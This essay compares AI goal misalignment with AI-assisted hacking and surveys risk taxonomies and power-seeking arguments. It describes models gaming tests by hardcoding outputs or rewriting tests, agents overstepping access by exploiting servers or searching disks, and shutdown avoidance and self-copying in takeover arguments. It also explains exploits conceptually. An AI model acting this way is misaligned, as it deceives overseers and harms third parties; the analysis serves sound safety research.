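# Long-run goal misalignment and near-term bounded risks from AI: how to weigh them

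## The two kinds of risk

Governments, AI laboratories and charitable funders don't have enough money or researchers to protect against every danger from artificial intelligence, so they have to divide what they have. Some people want the money to go to research on AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They expect this danger to grow as the systems act more independently, possibly until it threatens everyone. Others would rather spend it on preventing concrete harms with a limited worst case. Their usual example is hacking, since AI can find flaws in software and help people exploit them.

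### Goal misalignment

Goal misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Programming provides a simple example. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a computer scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup. Developers take a public software project as it stood just before somebody fixed a known bug. They give the model the project and a description of the bug, but withhold a set of tests that fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code. The model edits the project and earns the reward if the tests pass.

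Suppose the bug is in a function that counts the days between two dates, and one test checks that the function returns 4 for March 1 and March 5. A model can earn the reward by correcting the calculation. If it can see the test, it can also add a line that returns 4 for those two dates, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The developers wanted a working function but rewarded passing the test. Gui explains that because the reward only partly specifies the objective, training reinforces a trick that earns the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. A model can learn the trick without anyone programming it in, as long as it finds the trick often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

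Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the narrower term "test-oracle tampering" for changing whatever decides if the code is correct, such as the tests themselves or the stored list of expected outputs. Such tampering is hard to rule out because, as *Truthgate* (2026) points out, common coding benchmarks run their tests on the project as the agent leaves it, and the agent controls that project. The same paper describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that frontier models often pass even though its tasks have no legitimate solution, so every pass is a cheat.

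A model that rewrites a test may have picked up a habit that appears in situations resembling its training, rather than a goal. Gui, who studied models that searched for the official fix when they could not write one, takes roughly this view and calls the behaviour a learned shortcut. The distinction makes no difference to the owner of the broken date function, but it matters a great deal for predicting the model's behaviour, since a habit should stay close to the circumstances that produced it, whereas a goal would carry over into new ones.

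A model can also learn the wrong goal when the scoring is good. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists "goal misgeneralization" among its warning signs. This happens when a model competently pursues an unintended objective that works in training but fails or does harm somewhere new. If developers lock the tests away so thoroughly that only real fixes pass, "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward in every training run, and no score can show which goal the model has learned. The difference appears later, when a customer runs the model on a project whose tests anyone can edit.

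These risks are greater when a model acts autonomously. A chatbot that proposes a fake fix hands it to a person, who may notice. An agent is a model running in a loop. The surrounding software gives it a task, carries out each action it requests, such as reading a file or running a command, then reports the result and asks for the next step, until the model stops requesting actions. An agent can take many steps before any person looks, and those steps can have real effects. The harm depends heavily on what the agent can access. In Gui's experiments, some agents that were stuck on a hard problem searched the entire disk for a copy of the answer. They were in a sealed test environment and found nothing useful, but Gui notes that on a programmer's own computer the same commands would reach the home directory, other projects and stored credentials.

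The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this hypothetical. A tampered test is very far from it, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much people can learn about loss of control from such small cases.

Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. For example, any agent with permission to write files is capable of rewriting a test, and its propensity is how often it does so on a hard task. Harm from misalignment requires both. Misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask, requires much less of the system, because a person supplies the intent and the system only has to be able and willing to comply. A perfectly obedient system would, if anything,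 make misuse easier. An evaluation of hacking skill therefore provides a good deal of evidence about misuse and rather little about misalignment.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access or cause damage. In one classic form, a program sets aside memory for a hundred characters of input but never checks the input's length. Ordinary users type short entries, so the flaw can go unnoticed for years. An attacker sends a longer entry, designed so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and makes the program run the attacker's instructions.

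A well-meaning person who discovers a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows some time, commonly about ninety days, before publishing the details. This process is called disclosure. The maker uses the time to write and release a patch, a corrected piece of code. The patch protects no one until the people who run the software install it, and a hospital or a factory may take months to do so because it has to check that the new version will not stop its machines.

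Attackers can exploit the flaw (use it to break in) at any point after it is discovered. If an attacker finds it first, the maker has had zero days to prepare, which is why security people call it a "zero-day". Releasing a patch also creates a risk, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Attackers then race to break in before users update.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 followed most of this sequence. The US National Security Agency had discovered a flaw in Windows' network file sharing and kept it for its own operations. Microsoft released a patch in March. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. In May, two months after the patch, somebody built that code into a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals.

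Automated vulnerability discovery uses AI to find security flaws in software with little or no human help, which speeds up the first step of both attack and defense. Attackers and defenders can use the same tool because they do the same work until a flaw is found. An AI agent reads the code, guesses where the program fails to check its input properly, builds an input to test the guess, and observes whether the program crashes. A successful test gives the flaw's location in the code and an input that triggers it. A defender can send both to the software's maker as a bug report, while an attacker can use them to start developing a break-in.

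Software makers can run the tool on their own code before anyone else sees it, and they can fix what they find for every customer at once. An attacker, however, needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. The uplift that AI gives attackers, meaning the increase in their reach, speed or success, therefore depends on how quickly defenders install patches. AI can help write a patch, but it cannot as easily get a hospital to restart its scanners to install it. If flaws are found faster but patches are not installed faster, the number of known, unrepaired flaws grows.

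### When a risk is bounded

People who give priority to hacking over misalignment often base their case on the idea of a bounded risk. A risk is bounded if analysts can estimate a ceiling on its worst plausible harm and society can recover from that harm. An earthquake under a known city meets both conditions, because engineers can count the buildings and people, and cities rebuild. Some risks meet only one. Human extinction has a ceiling in one sense, since the death toll can't exceed the whole population, but no recovery is possible. Financial crises have so far always ended in recovery, but few economists would give a firm estimate of the worst one possible.

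A bounded risk can still be large. It can kill people and do harm in an ordinary year, while an unbounded risk may do no harm for a century because it does not occur. A bounded risk can even count as catastrophic, depending on the threshold a study uses.

Whether cyber risk meets the two conditions is disputed. Decades of incidents provide evidence about how much damage attacks do, and victims generally recover by restoring files from backups and replacing machines. But past attackers were short of skill and time, and AI eases both shortages, so the worst past attack may be a poor guide to how bad a future one could be. Recovery is also uncertain, because the same software component may run in millions of machines, and an attack that disabled electricity, payments and telephone networks together would hit systems that need one another to restart.

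Misalignment is not always an unbounded risk either. A model that rewrites a test may waste an afternoon of someone's work, and most of the misaligned behaviour seen so far has been bounded by any standard. People worry about the rare, extreme outcomes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. This comes close to making it unrecoverable by definition, although society may still be able to recover from damage that the operator cannot undo. A single event can also involve both risks, as when an agent breaks into computers that nobody asked it to attack, which happened several times in 2026.

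### Four questions in one

Deciding which risk matters more involves at least four questions: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it could come, and how much anyone can do about it. People who reach opposite conclusions sometimes agree on three of the four.

Expected loss is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible outcomes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reason this way when they write that even a five percent probability of the worst loss-of-control scenario should make it a national security priority. If the five percent is right, it is hard to disagree that the scenario deserves attention. But the argument leaves open whether another million dollars would lower that probability at all. Answering that requires an estimate of marginal value, the expected loss that one more unit of money or effort would remove.

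Invented numbers show how far the two measures can diverge. If one risk carries a 1 percent chance of a 10 trillion dollar loss and another causes a certain loss of 50 billion, the expected losses are 100 billion and 50 billion, so the unlikely disaster is twice as large. Suppose a grant would remove 0.01 percent of the expected loss from the disaster, or 10 million dollars, but the same grant would remove 0.1 percent of the certain loss, or 50 million. It would then do five times as much good against the smaller risk. If the research on the disaster worked ten times better than supposed, the grant would remove 100 million and the order would flip. The ranking therefore depends on how well the work succeeds, which is much harder to measure for misalignment than for, say, a programme that pays hospitals to install patches.

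Research that takes ten years helps little against a danger that arrives in three, which is a reason to start early. Waiting also has some value, because early work may address the wrong systems and a funder who waits learns which ones people build. How much weight each reason deserves depends a good deal on how far away the dangerous systems are.

### AI in late 2026

In this debate, "long-run" describes a danger that depends mostly on systems more capable than today's, not necessarily one that is decades away. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

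The best-known measure for such claims comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for each model, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works unattended for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

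METR investigated the AI company Anthropic from the inside and found that its models' capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because the published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, adds that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

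There is serious evidence on the other side. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November data that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI set six models to work on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee.

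These findings are more compatible than they first appear. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

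A computer can easily check whether an input crashes a program, so there is reason to expect AI to become good at finding vulnerabilities earlier than it becomes good at most kinds of work. Developers have no comparable check for whether a system's goals match what they intended.

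## How the literature draws the line between them

Sorting risks into kinds determines which harms people count together, so it affects which danger looks larger and which evidence seems relevant to it. It cannot show how likely or severe any of the risks is.

Two hypothetical cases are a good test of any scheme for separating these risks. In the first, a criminal asks an AI model to search a hospital's booking software for flaws, breaks in through one of them and demands a ransom. In the second, a company asks an AI agent for a sales report. The agent cannot open a file it needs, finds a copy on a supplier's server and exploits a flaw in the server to get it, although nobody asked it to touch that server. The technical work is much the same in both cases, and a timely patch would have stopped either break-in, but the first case is clearly misuse while the second looks like goal misalignment.

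### Near-term and long-term

People often call hacking a near-term risk and misalignment a long-term one. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object that writers use these words for four different things. The four, each a matter of degree, are how advanced the AI systems behind a problem are ("capabilities"), how far into the future its effects fall ("impacts"), how well anyone understands it ("certainty"), and how large the harm could be ("extremity").

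Prunkl and Whittlestone's table sorts other writers' definitions under these four dimensions, and some of the definitions use one dimension for near-term issues and another for long-term ones. Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. A harm that today's systems will cause in thirty years fits neither definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such harms, for example the gradual change in people's expectations of privacy as more applications collect their data.

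The confusion has also led people to rebut claims their opponents did not make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagree about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today, which a survey of arrival dates cannot settle.

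The time labels classify the two test cases poorly. Agents in 2026 can carry out both break-ins, and both do immediate damage. In 2020 the stray agent would have counted as a long-term problem because no system could do what it does. It is now a near-term problem, though the reason for worrying about it hasn't changed. The larger event that some people think the stray agent foreshadows still looks long-term, but they care about that event mainly because it would be so extreme.

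Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the labels too. They note that many "near-term" harms will persist for the foreseeable future, and that failures to control AI may do significant damage within a decade. They think one root disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable agents are, and that many disputes over urgency and money follow from it.

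Bristow and colleagues write about a quarrel between a stereotyped "Ethics" camp, concerned with bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and an "Alignment" camp concerned with extinction. Somebody who wants to pay hospitals to install security patches doesn't obviously belong to either. The case for prioritizing hacking usually rests on how well people understand the problem and how much they can do about it, whereas Bristow and colleagues trace the Ethics camp's priorities to a special concern for disadvantaged people. Arguments from the older quarrel therefore may not apply to the debate over hacking.

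### Who or what causes the harm

Sorting risks by cause works better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise from the way AI becomes part of economies and political systems, without any single actor intending the result. The chapter sorts by cause because this helps show where to intervene, and the test cases partly support this. Checking customers' identities and refusing suspicious requests may stop the criminal, but neither would help with the stray agent, whose customer is honest and whose task is innocent.

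The most thorough attempt to sort by cause is Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland keep up to date. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The researchers coded each risk, where they had enough information, by three questions:

- whether a human or an AI system causes it;
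- whether it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional);
- whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Each question also has an "other" category for risks that are mixed or unclear.

The criminal belongs under human, intentional and after deployment, the most common combination in the database, with 18 percent of the risks. The next most common, with 14 percent, is AI, unintentional and after deployment, which at first seems to fit the stray agent.

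However, the classification depends on whose goal counts. The company did not expect a break-in, but the agent broke in to get the file. If the coder treats the agent as the one pursuing a goal, the outcome was expected and the risk is intentional, which places it in a group with only 5 percent of the risks. Timing also matters, because Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users rather than just by developers. If the agent's developer was still testing it, the break-in happened before deployment, even though the supplier and its server were real. The corresponding pre-deployment groups hold 2 percent of the risks or less. The same event can therefore fall into any of four groups, depending on two judgements unrelated to the damage.

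These percentages measure how often people who list risks include a given kind, not how dangerous it is, so the lead of 18 over 14 is no reason to think that misuse matters more. A single coder classified each risk as its source presented it, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. The database also leaves out likelihood and severity, a gap that a Delphi study, which surveys experts over several rounds, is meant to fill.

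Slattery and colleagues also sort the risks by type of hazard or harm into 24 subdomains, including unfair discrimination, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. Cyberattacks share a subdomain with weapons and mass harm, under malicious actors and misuse. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones has a subdomain under system safety, a heading the team added because their starting taxonomy had no good place for such failures.

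The categories described so far separate the two risks, but the system-safety heading also includes a subdomain for AI with "dangerous capabilities", such as hacking, weapons development and deception. According to its description, mass harm from these capabilities may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or a malfunction. This subdomain therefore covers both the criminal, who also fits under cyberattacks, and the stray agent, which also fits under conflicting goals.

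The overlap is hard to avoid because both cases need a model that can find flaws in server software. They differ in the model's propensity, which a list of capabilities leaves out. The coders still had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk, so any count of cyber risks depends on their choices. Counting the whole system-safety heading as misalignment would also include hacking skill that criminals might use.

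Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. Slattery and colleagues classify them mostly as misuse, but note that one may also malfunction and cause harm that neither its developers nor its operators intended.

### Whether small harms stay small

None of these causes determines whether a risk is bounded, and Grey and Segerie classify severity separately. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Their catastrophic examples include AI-written malware that cripples a country's financial system or critical infrastructure, so by their definitions society could eventually recover from even a cyberattack that severe.

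*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt the line between the two kinds of risk, because it describes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could have withstood earlier.

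Her illustration is set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and privacy violations have become routine. AI-driven cyberattacks then hit power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information cannot coordinate a response. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

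On this account, the most harm a cyberattack can do depends partly on the condition of the society it hits. A blackout does more damage where banks, telephones and public trust are already failing. It also matters less who caused each disruption. If the stray agent's break-in shuts the supplier down for a week, it weakens the economy about as much as a criminal's would.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's spread from one region into a global emergency. That example shows that shocks travel quickly, but not that they become permanent, and most of the economies it disrupted recovered. Her scenario also depends on a trigger that would be an extraordinary disaster in any society, so it does little to support the idea that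 a modest shock could be enough.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that researchers should build monitoring systems and simulations to study it. This is a reasonable research programme, but until somebody carries it out, the accumulative route remains a possibility of unknown likelihood.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that existing AI can be an existential risk factor. This is something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or reduces people's ability to respond to one, but may not be an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.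 In the case of AI, governments that believe they are in an arms race may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons. None of this requires AI with human-level general intelligence.

The two arguments differ in where the catastrophe comes from. Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulated harms themselves end in collapse, while Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI makes some other catastrophe, such as nuclear war, more likely.

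The expected loss from a risk factor is D + Δp × L, where D is the direct damage, Δp is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss from that catastrophe. Suppose hacking does 50 billion dollars of direct damage a year, and the catastrophe would cost 500 trillion. If hacking raises the yearly probability of the catastrophe by one in ten thousand, it adds another 50 billion to the expected loss, doubling the total.

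The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure a change of one in ten thousand in the probability of nuclear war. The argument also applies to many things besides AI, including recessions and bad elections. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim as a hypothesis and largely set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so they do not estimate a net effect. Still, anyone who calls cyber harm bounded because its direct damage is limited has left out its effect on the probability of nuclear war, and needs to give a reason for thinking that effect is small.

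### Comparing the risks one dimension at a time

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions rather than sorting them into categories. The six risks it covers include cyber offense and two forms of loss of control. In the sudden form, a single AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over. In the gradual form, people hand over more and more work and decisions to AI until they lose their autonomy. Chin's threshold for a catastrophic risk is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, which differs from Grey and Segerie's threshold.

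| Dimension | Cyber offense | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does someone mean the harm? | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Succeeds | Succeeds | Variable in the text, succeeds in the summary |
| Entity: who acts? | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent or several? | One | One | Several |
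| Linearity: is there a direct chain of causes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach: does the harm spread to outsiders? | No | No | No |
| Order: is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of one? | Direct | Direct | Variable in the text, direct in the summary |

Sudden loss of control differs from cyber offense on only two of the seven dimensions, intent and entity, but from gradual loss of control on at least four. Its mechanism is therefore more like that of a cyberattack than that of people slowly surrendering control to machines.

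Some of the coding is doubtful, and Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. He codes cyber offense as harming only those directly involved, which is odd because patients suffer when a hospital's computers go down, and odder still for an event that could end in human extinction. He also treats cyber offense as intentional, while noting that AI agents could in theory carry out an attack without any human involvement. The stray agent is close to that case, and no person intended what it did.

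The stray agent matches sudden loss of control on every dimension except perhaps reach. It acts alone, it succeeds at something nobody wanted, and the harm follows directly. Chin restricts the scheme to risks that could be catastrophic, so it has no dimension for the size of the damage or whether it can be undone. As a result, a stolen sales file and the end of human control get nearly the same description. People who see small incidents as early warnings would say that this similarity supports their view. Their opponents can reply that a similar mechanism is poor evidence about an event of a very different size.

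His historical parallels also differ in quality. For cyber offense he cites Stuxnet, a cyberattack made without modern AI, in which a worm reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. His parallel for sudden loss of control is the Chilean military coup of 1973, which humans planned and carried out, and he takes the step-by-step pathway from a work of fiction. For the gradual form he uses the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost a trillion dollars from American share prices, though the market rebounded within half an hour.

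### What counts as loss of control

"Loss of control" refers to a result, however it comes about. The term covers people passively giving up control as well as systems undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. It may involve one system or many, and may happen by accident or on purpose.

A misaligned system can therefore stay under control. The company keeps control of the stray agent if it notices the break-in and shuts the agent down, but loses it if the agent has already copied itself to servers that nobody can find. The criminal could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a self-spreading hacking agent and then being unable to recall it. Loss of control would then begin as misuse, so preventing that misuse would reduce the danger that people who worry about misalignment care about most.

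For both risks, much depends on whether one means the ordinary cases or the worst ones, and several points are still disputed.

| | Goal misalignment | Misuse of AI-found software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A system pursues something its developers or users did not intend | A person uses AI to find and exploit a flaw |
| Intent | Developers and users do not want the harm. **Contested:** whether the system itself can intend it | The attacker wants the harm, or accepts it for gain |
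| Time | Small cases occur now. **Contested:** when, if ever, loss of control could follow | Now |
| Ceiling | Low for most cases so far. **Contested:** whether the worst case includes extinction | **Contested:** past damage suggests a limit, but AI may raise it, and Kasirzadeh argues that harms can accumulate |
| Reversibility | Small cases are usually reversible. Loss of control has no clear way back | Victims usually recover. **Contested:** whether society could recover from attacks on several essential systems at once |
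| Available evidence | Experiments and small incidents, with argument and analogy for the worst case. **Contested:** whether small cases predict large ones | Decades of attacks. **Contested:** how well they predict attacks that use AI |

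## The theoretical case that misaligned goals lead to catastrophe

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so the case that one might do so rests largely on argument. Critics complain that the argument is hard to pin down. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They were answering people who think that the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already set out a fairly standard version in six premises. Merging his first two leaves five:

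1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems have goals their makers did not intend.
3. Power would help the systems achieve those goals, so they seek it.
4. They gain enough power to disempower humanity, meaning that people can no longer decide their own future.
5. The loss is permanent.

The first premise now largely describes what AI companies are trying to do. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals. A system that runs a large engineering project has to notice obstacles, change its plans and keep going, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win no matter what its opponent does.

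It is less clear how single-minded such systems would be. Most formal work assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning it scores every outcome and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Some theorists expect training to produce such agents because others could exploit any agent that chose differently. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes expected utility maximization but doubts this argument for it.

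### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. A highly intelligent machine would therefore not necessarily see that harming people is wrong. Bostrom argues that this could be so even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp them.

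The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. It therefore removes one reason to expect good goals but gives no reason to expect bad ones. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that it would be easy to give a chosen goal to a superintelligence (a system far better than people at almost everything).

People therefore turn to training. Training rewards behaviour rather than goals, so MIRI compares it to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that they now satisfy with junk food. The analogy is loose because developers choose the training examples, inspect the results and try again, and evolution did none of these things.

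The second premise is easy to accept in a weak form that does not lead to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, adds that to cause catastrophe, the flaw in a badly specified goal would have to be subtle enough that developers still deployed the system for important work, yet lead to an extreme departure from what they wanted after deployment. A system that understood its situation and hid its goals would meet both conditions, which is why deception matters so much in this literature.

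### Why power is useful for almost any goal

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on survival itself, because it can't calculate more digits once someone switches it off.

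Giving an AI a modest goal may not stop it from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to recheck its count and become more certain that it is right. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep acquiring resources if doing so has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

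He also notes that an agent may not find resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to acquire them easily, or if rivals already hold them. He concedes that nobody fully understands how the reasons change when several superintelligences compete.

Tarsney puts the idea into mathematical form. His agent faces a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Its goals consist of a score for each outcome. Nobody knows these scores, so he draws them at random without favouring any outcome. An option gives the agent more power if it leaves a wider range of outcomes and probabilities that the agent can still reach. On three of his four definitions of "wider", an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful option than the less powerful one. On the fourth, it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option.

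However, these definitions leave many pairs of options unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict which option an agent will choose without some knowledge of its goals. A version of his proof with ten possible outcomes shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1 in 4 and leaves the other nine at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dreads a single outcome and likes the rest equally prefers A, because A guarantees an outcome it likes, while B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the one it dreads. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9.

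The problem mostly disappears when the agent can get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome with near certainty and would do well whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of gaining such power, and may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and requires sacrifices.

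One agent's power, in his sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

### From useful to pursued

The word "so" in the third premise carries a lot of weight. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he separates three claims:

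- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, and the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad argues that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful to them, since they have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that agents will pursue something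 to the point of catastrophe needs still more support, since most people want some money and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments leave Catastrophic Goal Pursuit unproven, which doesn't mean that it is false.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem works by counting the ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which puts it in a single state it can never leave, or stay on and settle in any of four other states. Across all the ways of assigning five different rewards to these five states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one fifth. An agent that cares about the long run therefore avoids shutdown in the other four fifths.

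Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the first leads to the second. He also thinks the argument from counting states proves too much. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 states and the four alternatives stay the same, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 96 percent of the time. Either designers can solve the problem by offering AI systems Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

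His last objection, that training does not choose an agent's values at random, is the most damaging. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of worse options does not make it a matter of luck that he helped.

Defenders can reply that the argument needs less than Thorstad demands. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, and one would be enough if it could take over alone. Tarsney argues that if most possible goals favour seeking power, and developers can't reliably check before deployment that training has removed the tendency, they should not be extremely confident that it has gone. He writes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of values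 he already has, and the dispute is about whether AI systems will have such values.

Thorstad's evidence against this case includes a conversation with GPT-4o, which he told to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The conversation is evidence against the old fear that a machine would take its instructions too literally, but much weaker evidence against the fear that it would understand them and pursue something else. Testing the second fear requires experiments on what models do.

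The defenders' reply preserves the argument as a warning. It does not support MIRI's much stronger view that extinction is the default outcome.

### Only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

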